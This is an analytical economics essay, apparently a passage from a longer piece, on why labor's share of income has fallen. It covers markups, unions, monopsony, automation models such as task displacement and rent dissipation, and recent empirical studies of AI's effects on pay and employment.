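I think higher markups probably explain some of the decline, but less than the headline estimates imply.

### Globalization and weaker unions

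Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found in 2013 that labor's share fell most in the American industries where imports increased most. They suggested that firms had moved the labor-intensive parts of production abroad, leaving American operations with a lower labor share. The threat of moving can also hold down pay at factories that stay. But trade cannot explain the falls in retail and wholesale, where the work has to be done near the customer. Karabarbounis and Neiman also found that labor's share fell in China, which received much of the work that moved abroad.

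In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020), Stansbury and Summers attribute the fall to workers' loss of bargaining power. About a third of American private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, and about 6% do now. Stansbury and Summers estimate that the extra pay workers got from being in a union, a high-paying industry or a large firm fell from 12% of the net value added of nonfinancial corporations in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s. That is enough to account for the whole fall in the sector's net labor share. They argue that declining worker power, unlike rising monopoly power, also explains why unemployment could fall so low in the 2010s without setting off inflation.

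*What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, from econjared's economics newsletter, gives more recent evidence that workers have lost power. Before 2000, the labor share usually recovered once unemployment was low, because employers had to compete for staff. Lately it has fallen despite low unemployment.

The timing of the decline weakens the union explanation. American unions lost members fastest in the late 1970s and 1980s, but the labor share barely moved until about 2000. Contracts and pay norms may take years to erode, but two decades is a long lag. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the decline to the spread of executives with business degrees. This related explanation works through managers and does not depend on unions.

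### What manufacturing data imply about monopsony

Monopsony can explain the decline only if employers' power over wages grew.

Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the U.S. Labor Market*, measured the wage markdown using confidential Census data on American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2014. They estimated how much output each plant would gain from a little more labor and compared this with what the plant spent on labor. Either a markup or a markdown can create a gap between the two. A plant's power over the prices it charges distorts its spending on materials in the same way as its spending on labor, so they used materials to remove the markup.

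On average, a worker's marginal revenue product was 1.53 times the wage, so workers received 65 cents of each dollar they added. This 35% markdown is well above the 10% to 20% that seems most plausible for a typical employer, perhaps partly because the method leaves out hiring costs.

The average markdown in American manufacturing, a measure of employers' power over wages, shrank between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, then grew sharply until the data end. Labor's share of manufacturing income was falling while employers' power was shrinking, so monopsony cannot have caused that part of the decline. Yeh and colleagues conclude that their results debunk the claim that monopsony drove the falling labor share. That seems right for the period before the early 2000s but too strong for the years after, when the markdown rose and the national labor share fell, as the claim predicts. Manufacturing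 also employs fewer than one American worker in ten, and nobody has a comparable series for offices, shops and hospitals.

They also found that the markdown did not track the concentration of local employment, which many researchers had used as a proxy for employers' power. Employers can gain power over their workers even as the number of employers in a town grows.

### Other countries

Karabarbounis and Neiman found that labor's share fell in 42 of the 59 countries with at least 15 years of data. Karabarbounis reports in a later survey that the decline continued in the United States and elsewhere, according to the abstract quoted in Jayakumar's *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026). The International Labour Organization estimated that the worldwide share fell by 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022.

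Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) doubt that the decline is as global as it looks. Official figures for companies in many European countries include housing and some self-employed people, which American figures leave out. When they treated these the same way in every country, they found that the labor share was roughly stable in the large European economies and fell mainly in North America.

If they are right, causes common to all rich countries cannot fully explain the fall. Computers, for example, got cheaper in Germany and France too. Britain does not fit the union explanation well, since its unions shrank and its large companies stopped sharing profits with staff, yet its overall labor share has not fallen as America's has. Causes that are stronger in the United States fit better, including the growth of its largest companies, the 1986 tax change and its limited protections for workers.

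### How much of the fall since 2022 is due to AI

FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, a page of the St. Louis Fed's database, has the annual figures for employees' pay:

| Year | Pay as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 53.0% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2023 | 51.5% |
| 2024 | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |
| 2026, third quarter | 49.6% |

Labor's share of income fell 1.3 points between 2021 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out, and only 0.8 points over the next three years. DiSalvo and York likewise find that capital's net share rose the most in 2020 and 2021. Labor's share has fallen another 1.3 points since 2025.

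Tariffs explain part of the fall. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken subtracted taxes on production and imports from the output of private nonfarm businesses because customs duties had surged. On that measure, the labor share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and did not fall further through the first quarter of 2026. Prakken expects AI agents to lower the share eventually, because they are close substitutes for some workers and are quickly getting cheaper, but he found no sign of this effect.

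The latest drop came after that data ended. A rule given by econjared helps to take it apart:

change in labor share ≈ growth in pay − growth in prices − growth in productivity

The November figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as annual rates, are:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | +4.0% | +2.9% |
| Prices businesses received | +7.0% | +2.0% |
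| Output per hour | +2.1% | +3.6% |
| Labor share | −5.1% | −2.7% |

Rising prices caused most of the fall in labor's share in the second quarter, when productivity growth was ordinary. Pay usually lags a burst of inflation. In the Fortune article *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes this burst to oil. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion that quarter at an annual rate, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Some of the fall in labor's share should reverse if inflation slows and workers win raises to make up for the higher prices.

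An AI effect is more plausible in the third quarter. The December revision raised productivity growth to 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Over the past four quarters, output per hour at nonfinancial corporations grew 5.0% and their profit per unit of output grew 18.7%. But one quarter of fast growth is weak evidence, because productivity also grew at a 4.5% rate in the third quarter of 2025 and then slowed to 1.2%. Daco credits most of the recent gains to a decade of older automation, cost cutting and investment.

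Azar and colleagues found a 4.9% pay gap between office occupations more and less exposed to AI, which gives a rough upper limit on how much AI has reduced labor's share by holding down wages. If the average worker in those industries lost half that, and the industries account for a third of the national payroll, total pay would be about 0.8% lower. With output unchanged, that would lower the labor share by 0.4 points. The share of gross domestic income going to employees has fallen 2.1 points since 2022, so AI's effect on wages would explain about a fifth of the decline. The pay gap estimate is uncertain, and the true figure could be close to zero.

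AI can also lower labor's share without reducing anyone's pay. Companies that sell chips and computing power earn large profits with few employees, and the servers they sell wear out quickly, which increases depreciation. The calculation above includes neither effect, and both would grow with spending on data centers even if AI replaced no workers.

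## When does automation raise wages, and when does it lower them?

Whether automation raises or lowers wages depends mostly on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker it replaces and what that worker can do next. Economists usually study the question with a model that treats work as a set of tasks, developed by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale.

### Work as a set of tasks

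A clerk who handles an insurance claim reads the form, checks the policy, phones the customer and approves the payment. In the task model, a firm gives each of these tasks to whichever person or machine does it most cheaply. Automation happens when a machine becomes the cheaper way to do a task that people used to do.

Automation affects pay in two opposite ways, as Restrepo explains in *Automation* (2023), a review of the research. The displacement effect lowers pay, because the people who did the automated task have fewer tasks to do and employers need less of their labor. The productivity effect raises pay, because the product becomes cheaper to make, so customers can afford more of everything and firms need more labor for the tasks that people still do.

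The displacement effect depends on how many tasks machines take over, while the productivity effect depends on how much they save on each task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it replaces workers but saves little, leaving almost nothing to offset the displacement. MIT Sloan's extreme example is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which led to delays and malfunctions. Elon Musk later admitted the attempt was a mistake.

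### The same tasks with a small and a large saving

Suppose producing a country's output takes 100 tasks. Clerks do 20 of them, other workers do 40 and machines do 40. Buyers spend 1% of their money on each task, however cheap it becomes. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) shows that in this case, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, labor's share of costs equals the share of tasks that machines don't do. Suppose also that clerks can't do the other workers' jobs and firms can buy any number of machines at a constant price. AI then takes over 2 of the clerks' 20 tasks.

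Clerks now receive 18% of output instead of 20%, so their pay grows more slowly than other workers' pay. In logarithms, the gap is ln(20/18), or 0.105. The other thing that pins down pay is competition, which forces firms to sell at cost. Since pay here means what a salary can buy, any saving on the two automated tasks has to come back as higher pay in the 58 tasks that people still do:

18 × growth in clerks' pay + 40 × growth in others' pay = 2 × saving per automated task

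All three terms are again in logarithms. With these two conditions I can compare an AI that does the tasks for 5% less than the clerks did with one that does them for 99% less:

| | 5% saving | 99% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's salary (was $90,000) | $83,800 | $98,100 |
| Other workers' pay | +3.5% | +21% |
| Average pay | +0.1% | +17% |
| Labor share (was 60%) | 58% | 58% |

The labor share falls by the same amount in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the clerks gained or lost. Their pay breaks even at a saving of about 88%, when AI does for 12 cents what a clerk did for a dollar. Few earlier machines saved nearly that much. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, put the saving from industrial robots at about 30%, and at that rate the clerks would earn about $84,700.

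The clerks' losses also depend on the assumption that they can't change jobs. If they could do the other workers' jobs just as well, everyone's pay would rise by the same percentage, 0.2% with the small saving and 17% with the large one. Restrepo argues in a review that, in general, a group's pay falls only if its members can't easily move to other tasks and the saving is small. In practice people can move, but they lose something by doing so. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that workers whose tasks disappear bear about 40% of the impact, and the rest falls on the people they then compete with for jobs.

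The effect on wages also depends on whether the lost tasks are concentrated among certain groups of workers. If AI took over a tenth of every occupation's tasks at a 5% cost saving, no group would fall behind another, and in this example everyone's pay would rise by about 0.6%.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation could benefit workers, but only if AI vastly outperforms them. It opens with the payments company Block, which announced in February 2026 that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI tools. Such an announcement shows how many workers are displaced but not how much the firm saves.

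Industrial robots raised output and lowered labor's share of it. A study in Restrepo's review found that in American industries that went from no robots to 10 per thousand workers, value added rose 12.5%, employment fell 6.25% and the labor share fell by 5 percentage points. In Europe, going from no robots to the level used in car factories at least roughly doubled value added per worker and raised average wages by about 10%.

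### Better machines and new tasks

Once a machine has taken over a task, further improvements to it help workers because they lower costs without displacing anyone else. In the example, an AI that starts with a 5% saving and improves until it saves 99% would first cut the clerks' salaries to $83,800 and then raise them to $98,100. So-so automation can therefore become the better kind, although a clerk who retires before that happens only loses. If AI keeps taking over new tasks while it improves at the old ones, the losses and gains overlap, and the clerks may never see a clear recovery.

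New tasks for people help workers more directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises both the demand for labor and the labor share. If insurers need people to audit the AI's decisions and handle appeals, and clerks do both, the clerks again do 20 tasks, now out of 102, and receive 19.6% of output. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

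The number of tasks AI will create is hard to forecast because nobody can list them in advance. New tasks also help workers only as long as workers do them more cheaply than AI, and an AI that can process claims may soon be able to audit claims too.

### One threshold for the labor share and another for the wage

The elasticity of substitution between labor and AI, σ (sigma), is defined like the elasticity between labor and capital in general. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use σ% more AI per worker.

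*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* derives what σ means for pay from this production function:

Y = K^α × (H^r + A^r)^((1 − α)/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is output, H is hours of work, A is AI capital adjusted for its quality, and K is all other capital, such as buildings and vehicles. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to that other capital, about 0.33. Let a be AI's share of the income that labor and AI receive together, which the model sets at about 21%. If AI capital grows by 1% while hours and other capital stay the same, the changes in percent are:

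output per hour: (1 − α) × a

labor share: −(1 − 1/σ) × a

wage: (1 − α) × a − (1 − 1/σ) × a

The average wage is the labor share times output per hour, so its percentage change is roughly the sum of theirs. Automation raises the wage through the productivity effect and lowers it through the displacement effect. The labor share falls whenever σ is above 1, but the wage falls only if the displacement effect is larger than the productivity effect, which requires σ to be above 1/α, or about 3. When σ is between 1 and about 3, AI raises pay while lowering the labor share.

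The table shows the effect of 10% more AI capital. The middle column shows my extension of the model, in which firms respond to AI by adding other capital until that capital earns its old return. The wage then rises by a/σ for each 1% of extra AI, which is positive at any σ.

| σ | Wage, other capital fixed | Wage, after other capital grows | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +2.8% | +3.4% | +1.4% |
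| 1 | +1.4% | +2.1% | 0 |
| 2 | +0.4% | +1.0% | −1.0% |
| 3 | 0 | +0.7% | −1.4% |
| 5 | −0.3% | +0.4% | −1.6% |
| 10 | −0.5% | +0.2% | −1.9% |

(The last column is a percentage change in the share, so −1.0% takes it from 53% to about 52.5%.)

The wage threshold therefore matters mainly while offices, power plants and other equipment lag behind AI. The labor-share threshold applies whether or not they lag. The wage result also fits Restrepo's finding that automation raises the average wage in any competitive economy that can expand its capital at a constant cost. Some groups of workers can still lose, but these formulas can't show it because they treat all workers as identical.

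Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* uses 2, a deliberately cautious choice that is well above most estimates for capital in general. Most of those estimates are below 1, and at such values more AI would raise both pay and the labor share.

Those estimates don't reassure me much, because they describe how firms respond to prices when machines can do a more or less fixed set of tasks. When machines take over new tasks, the adopting firm's labor share falls at any σ. An AI system that writes claim letters this year and negotiates settlements next year is taking over new tasks. The value of σ is also likely to be higher for AI that substitutes for people more closely than a forklift or a spreadsheet does.

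### Could workers earn more if their share were smaller?

Autor and Kausik go further and argue that labor's share is now above the level that would maximize the average wage. Their theorem takes the average wage as the labor share times output per hour, and assumes that output per hour depends only on capital per hour of work and how labor-intensive the technology is, which the labor share measures. For a given amount of capital per hour, a more automated technology gives workers a smaller share but may produce more. The wage is highest where cutting the labor share by 1% would raise output per hour by 1%. Capital per hour alone therefore determines both the labor share that maximizes the wage and the maximum wage.

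The proof is short and I see nothing wrong with it. But it doesn't show whether the actual labor share is above or below the best one, so Autor and Kausik estimate this from data on 12 countries. They conclude that the share is too high in all 12, by the smallest margin in Italy and the largest in Denmark. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labor share raises wages by 2.4%. The US share fell by about 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, which would have added roughly 0.24% a year to wages, or 16% of their total growth. In the other 11 countries, the share rose slightly from 1995 to 2021, and Autor and Kausik estimate that this held wage growth back by about 6%.

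These estimates have a serious problem, which is easiest to see in the Cobb–Douglas case. Their American estimate of σ is 0.92, so that case is close to the one they use. The formula for the percentage change in wages when the labor share rises by 1% is then:

1 − labor share × ln(capital per hour)

The logarithm of capital per hour depends on the units. Their estimate of 2.4% implies about $180 of capital per hour of work. With a labor share of 60%, the formula gives:

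| Unit for capital per hour | Amount | Wage after a 1% fall in the labor share | Wage-maximizing labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | 18,000 | +4.9% | 10% |
| Dollars | 180 | +2.1% | 19% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.18 | −2.0% | 100% |

The three answers can't all be right for the same economy. They differ because, in this formula, output per hour doesn't depend on the labor share when capital per hour equals 1. Measuring capital in dollars therefore assumes that a labor-intensive economy and a highly automated one would be equally productive with $1 of capital per hour. Measuring it in thousands of dollars raises that amount to $1,000. Autor and Kausik could have tried to estimate the amount, but their regression fixes it at one dollar for the United States and one euro for the other countries.

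The calculation of the effect of a lower labor share holds total factor productivity constant. But that measure already includes much of what automation adds to output, so the calculation may count the gain twice.

The theorem assumes competitive markets, which limits the result further. The 16% figure is calculated as if better technology caused the entire fall in the labor share. But some of the fall probably came from higher markups and some from business owners taking their salaries as profit for tax reasons, neither of which raised productivity. I would keep the theorem's lesson, that a lower labor share can go with higher pay, but put little weight on the 16%.

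### Why firms automate well-paid jobs first

Suppose one of the insurance clerks earns $90,000 a year but could earn only $80,000 elsewhere, and an AI system could do the clerk's job for $85,000. The office saves $5,000 by replacing the clerk, who loses $10,000. The country is $5,000 worse off, since it has spent $85,000 on AI to free up a person whose work elsewhere is worth $80,000. If the clerk earned the going rate of $80,000, the office would have no reason to automate.

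Acemoglu and Restrepo call this rent dissipation. The clerk's extra $10,000 is a rent, which might come from union bargaining, a licensing rule or an employer that pays well to motivate its staff. A firm compares the cost of a machine with the wage it pays, not with what the worker could earn elsewhere. So if machines could do high-rent and low-rent jobs equally well, firms would automate the high-rent ones first. Extra pay for dangerous or unpleasant work is different, because automating that work spares someone the danger or discomfort.

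Monopsony gives firms a similar reason to automate too much. At the office where φ is 4, employing one more clerk costs $112,500, because the office must also raise everyone else's pay to attract that clerk. So it would pay $100,000 for a system that does the work of one clerk, even though a clerk's salary is $90,000.

To measure rent dissipation, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated the share of each group's tasks that automation took over between 1980 and 2016, using the spread of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery in each industry and the number of routine jobs the group held there. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks. For every 10 percentage points of tasks a group lost, its average pay fell by about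 20% relative to other groups.

Within groups, pay fell by about 16% among the lowest earners and by 25% to 30% among those between the 70th and 90th percentiles. The lowest earners presumably had no rents to lose, so the extra loss higher up looks like lost rents. At the very top of each group, pay fell by close to the same amount as at the bottom, which makes sense if some of the best-paid jobs were impossible to automate.

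Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this explanation by looking at where people went. Automation had pushed workers out of jobs that paid more than similar people earned elsewhere. Workers seldom quit these jobs, and those who were laid off from them lost a lot of income. Depending on the measure, the automated jobs had paid 19% to 45% more than the workers' alternatives, with a central estimate of 35%.

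They then used their model to calculate the effect of automation on the whole economy from 1980 to 2016:

| | Without the loss of rents | With the loss of rents |
|---|---|---|
| Average real wage | +4.5% | +0.5% |
| Men without a college degree | −2.4% | −8.0% |
| Women without a college degree | +2.4% | −2.2% |
| Total factor productivity | +3.0% | +0.3% |

On these figures, the loss of rents wiped out about 90% of the productivity gain from automation. If the automated jobs had paid only 20% above the going rate, the loss would have wiped out about 60% of the gain. If they had paid 50% above it, automation would have lowered the average wage by 0.7%. Total factor productivity rose by 30% over the period, so nearly all of that growth must have come from other technologies.

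The 4.5% gain is only about 0.12% a year, half of what Autor and Kausik attribute to the falling labor share. After accounting for lost rents, it is about 0.01% a year. The two studies cover different periods, and the study that found the 4.5% gain counts only automation, but I trust it more because it relies on differences between groups of workers rather than on the choice of a unit.

The 90% estimate is still fragile. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that every kind of automation cut costs by 30%, a figure that comes from factory robots. If the average saving had been 60%, the same loss of rents would have offset a little under half of the gain. Some of what they count as rent may also be the value of experience. A machinist who earns less after a layoff may have had skills that were useful only at the old plant, and losing the use of those skills would reduce output whatever caused the layoff.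 Accounting for unpleasant working conditions lowers one of their main estimates only from 37% to 28%.

Rent dissipation does the most damage when AI costs only slightly less than the people it replaces. If an AI system could do a clerk's work for $900 a year, a firm would replace an $80,000 clerk as readily as a $90,000 one, so it would have little reason to single out well-paid jobs. The $90,000 clerk would still lose the $10,000 rent, but the firm would save $89,100, and the country would gain even after counting the clerk's loss.

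The pay losses so far in American occupations exposed to AI don't look much like rent dissipation. Azar and colleagues found the largest losses in starting pay for junior positions, where rents are probably small. But starting pay doesn't measure the losses of experienced clerks who lose a good job and have to take a worse one.

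## What has happened to pay where AI is already in use?

Studies of how AI has affected pay since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 have reached very different results. One American study found that workers in occupations exposed to AI gained more than $4,600 a year relative to other workers, while another found that they lost about $4,800. Researchers in Denmark found no change. Most of the disagreement comes from which workers the researchers compared and whether they knew who was using AI.

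### People who use chatbots in Denmark

The best data on actual use come from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers, and matched their answers to government records of each person's monthly pay and hours. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied at the end of 2024.

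Chatbot users earned more than similar people in the same occupation who didn't use chatbots, by about 9% if their employer encouraged their use and 4% if it didn't. But they already had this advantage before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After that, the pay of users and non-users moved in parallel, and by December 2024 the estimated effect of using a chatbot was close to zero. The data rule out an average effect above 2%.

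A survey without pay histories can easily mislead about AI's effect on pay. In a June 2026 Software Finder survey of 1,005 American workers, those who resisted AI earned about 20% less than those who embraced it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*). The Danish records suggest that gaps like this mostly reflect which workers take up AI, rather than an effect of AI on their pay.

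Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay even among people who used chatbots every day, people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day, or people whose employers provided a chatbot, training and encouragement together. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not changed their earnings.

Ordinary rent sharing would also produce a result near zero. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reported that chatbots saved their users 2.8% of their working time, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. If a clerk at the insurance office turned all of that time into extra output, it would be worth about $4,200 a year. When a single firm becomes more productive, pay typically rises by about 0.1% for each 1% gain, so the clerk would get a raise of 0.28%, or about $250. The study can rule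 out only effects above 2%, so it would miss such a raise. The Danish data therefore show that pay did not rise in line with the time saved, but they don't show whether firms shared the gains at the usual rate or not at all.

The 2025 version also estimated that workers received 3% to 7% of the productivity gain as higher earnings. For the clerk, that would be $75 to $175 a year, or 2 to 4 cents of each extra dollar. The main text of the 2026 version no longer gives this estimate. The 2026 version follows people for six months longer, but its margin of error is wider, ruling out effects above 2% rather than 1%. A raise of 0.1% or 0.2% is far too small for either version to detect, so the 3% to 7% estimate is weak evidence on its own.

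About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Some may still have benefited in ways that don't appear in pay records, because users at firms that encouraged chatbots reported more job satisfaction. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that people may accept unchanged pay in exchange for easier or more interesting work.

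Users who changed occupation did much better, with earnings growing 12 percentage points more between November 2022 and December 2024 than those of other employed Danes. Users were also more likely to change occupation, especially to IT support and office work, where newcomers don't need a license and can choose their own tools. A chatbot may help a newcomer do a job that used to require more experience. But Humlum and Vestergaard compared users who moved with all employed Danes, most of whom stayed in the same occupation. People often change occupation for a raise, so the 12 points include whatever these users would have gained by moving without a chatbot. About 3 of the 12 points come from moving into occupations that pay more on average.

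### Exposed workers and their colleagues

Evidence from American tax records is more encouraging. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) linked the records to a mandatory Census Bureau survey of firms and selected firms that had started using AI in 2021 or 2022. It compared the workers most exposed to AI, such as management analysts and health records specialists, with less exposed colleagues at the same firm in the same year. After the firm adopted AI, pay grew 2% to 3% faster for the most exposed tenth of workers.

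At firms that reduced their staff, however, exposed workers had lost ground on pay two years after adoption, by 5.7 to 7.3 log points (roughly 5.5% to 7%). At firms that expanded, the additional effect on exposed workers was small and could be due to chance. This fits the replacement-cost explanation for why firms share gains, because a shrinking firm has less need to keep its experienced staff. Only 6% of firms using AI said they had cut jobs because of it, while 10% said they had expanded and 83% reported no effect on the size of their workforce.

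The raises were larger in occupations where firms did their own AI research. About half of the firms that used AI most heavily did such research. These companies are more like the patent firms than an office with a ready-made chatbot is, so the 2% to 3% figure is probably too optimistic for most firms using AI now.

Chequer and colleagues compared exposed workers with their coworkers, so they could not detect changes that affected everyone at a firm. If the insurance office gave all its staff a 3% raise after adopting AI, or froze everyone's pay, the gap between the two groups wouldn't change. They also did not measure how much the firms gained, so their result can't be used to calculate how many cents of each dollar gained went to workers. Their pay records end in 2023, when few firms had put chatbots to serious use. They have linked 2024 pay records to a newer survey that asks about chatbots,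 but the Census Bureau has not yet released those results.

### What executives report

At the end of 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026) asked 734 executives, mostly chief financial officers, how much AI had changed output and pay at their firms and what they expected for 2026. Large firms here have at least 500 employees.

| Change due to AI | Small firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) | Large firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2026 (expected) |
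|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +1.7% | +3.0% | +2.1% | +3.1% |
| Labor cost per worker | −0.1% | −0.4% | 0.0% | −0.3% |
| Revenue | +0.5% | +1.8% | +1.0% | +1.8% |
| Employment | 0.0% | +0.1% | 0.0% | −0.7% |

Taken at face value, these answers mean that workers got none of the gain in 2025 and that firms expect to spend slightly less on each worker in 2026. The expected fall is more striking because the executives also expect to employ fewer clerks and more engineers and data analysts. Technical staff usually earn more, so that change alone would raise the average cost per worker.

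The survey is too coarse to detect a small raise, though, because executives chose from a list of ranges and the smallest increase was 1% to 5%. If AI raised output per worker by 2% and the firm passed on a tenth of that, pay would rise by 0.2%, and the executive would choose "little to no change".

Firms may also have had little extra money to share with workers so far. Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity from the revenue and employment changes that the same executives reported, and found a gain of only about 0.6% in 2025, much less than the gain in output per worker. They think revenue is arriving late, or that some of the improvement is in quality that customers don't yet pay extra for.

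### Whole industries

Studies of particular workers or firms miss new companies and people who change employers. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) includes both by studying whole industries, using records that cover nearly all American employers. AI can do more of an industry's work in some states than in others because the mix of jobs differs. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers than the oil industry in Oklahoma. Johnston and Makridis calculated this exposure to AI from the jobs each industry had before the pandemic.

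Makridis and Johnston report in ProMarket that by 2024, an industry with one standard deviation more exposure to AI produced about 10% more output, employed 3.9% more people and had a 4.8% larger wage bill. If such an industry started with $100 million in output and a 60% labor share, its output would rise to $110 million and its wage bill from $60 million to $62.9 million, so workers would receive about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output.

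The article also says that AI reduced the labor share by five percentage points, which doesn't match its other figures. Dividing $62.9 million by $110 million gives a labor share of 57.2%, which is 2.8 points below the original 60%. That is a decline of about 5%, so "percentage points" seems to be a mistake for "percent".

The working paper's abstract gives a 7% increase in output. If the wage bill still rose by 4.8%, workers received 41 cents of each extra dollar of output and the labor share fell to 58.8%. Workers' share of the gain depends heavily on which output estimate is right, but the labor share fell under both.

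The 29 cents includes the pay of newly hired people, so it is not comparable with the 5 to 10 cents that workers at an ordinary firm would get as raises. About four-fifths of the increase in the wage bill went to extra jobs. Output per worker rose by 5.9% and average pay by 0.9%. This is an elasticity of 0.15, or a raise of about 9 cents for each extra dollar of output per worker, the same as the estimate for Portuguese exporters. With the lower figure for output, the elasticity would be 0.29 and the raise about 17 cents.

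Johnston and Makridis separated tasks that AI can do alone from tasks where it needs a person to work with it. Where it needs a person, employment rose by about 4% and pay also rose. Where it can work alone, employment did not change significantly and the total wage bill fell slightly. The employment gains appeared mainly in states where people changed jobs often before AI arrived. States with little turnover had no employment gains and smaller pay gains. This fits the idea that workers get a larger share of productivity growth when they can easily leave their jobs.

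The timing is a reason for doubt, because the effects began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to early business tools, such as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and the marketing tool Jasper. But GitHub opened Copilot to its first testers only in June 2021 and put it on general sale a year later. In the Census surveys that Chequer and colleagues used, only 2.9% to 4.6% of firms used AI in production, though these firms employed 13% to 21% of workers.

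The pandemic is another possible cause. Johnston and Makridis controlled for changes that affected a whole state or a whole industry, but not for changes specific to one industry in one state. Industries with many programmers and writers could move to remote work more easily, and may have grown faster from 2021 even without AI. If so, the 10% is too high, and the 29 cents partly reflects how firms divided the gains from the pandemic recovery.

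### Occupations with opposite results

Researchers can detect a fall in the going rate for clerical work only by comparing clerks with people in other occupations. Two studies that made such comparisons found opposite effects, though both measured exposure to AI using records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that weekly pay in the more exposed half of occupations rose by $89 (more than $4,600 a year) in 2010 prices after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar occupations in the less exposed half. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a white paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, estimates a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million exposed workers, or about $4,800 each. According to Lichtenberg, Apollo found that real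 wages in heavily exposed occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less after 2023 than in others. The lowest-paid quarter lost 10.7%, while Apollo detected no loss for the highest-paid quarter. Neither study found a loss of jobs.

A change in how a government survey records high pay may explain part of the gain that Chen and colleagues found in its data. Until April 2024, the survey recorded all weekly pay above $2,884 as $2,884. Since then, it has recorded anyone above the limit as earning the average pay of the top 3% of earners. Exposed occupations pay more than others, so the new rule would raise their average by more. Their pay rose sharply in 2024 and 2025.

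Another weakness of Apollo's estimate, shared by Chen and colleagues' estimate, is that Claude's users are not typical workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) tested how much this matters for estimates of AI's effect on employment. Replacing one chatbot's records with another's changed the estimate by a factor of 1.9, and records from the consumer and business versions of one company's product gave effects in opposite directions. When they adjusted the records to match the actual American workforce, the estimates shrank by 42% to 93%. If Apollo's estimated loss of 6.7 points shrank as much, it would be between 0.5 and 3.9 points. Apollo could also match only 321 of about 800 occupations.

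Even a good exposure score is an imperfect guide to actual AI use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a representative sample of American workers which tasks they used AI for, and found that exposure scores only partly explained their answers. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, estimate that a little over a third of American workers used generative AI at the end of 2025. Many people in exposed jobs therefore don't use it, and a pay gap between occupations can have causes unrelated to AI.

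Azar and colleagues found a 4.9% relative decline in the pay of exposed office occupations. They scored occupations by their tasks and did not use chatbot records, so their estimate is more credible than either of the other two results, although it is sensitive to weighting.

### Fewer young workers at the same pay

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. They found very little effect on pay but a large one on the number of young people with jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. That left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others.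 Older workers had no comparable gap.

Employers mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people. Workers already in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose them. Employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and held steady or grew where they use it to help with their own work.

Base pay changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI. People who stayed with the same employer got slightly smaller raises in exposed jobs, and starting pay for young workers showed no clear link with exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may be slow to change pay. Their records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid, exposed jobs.

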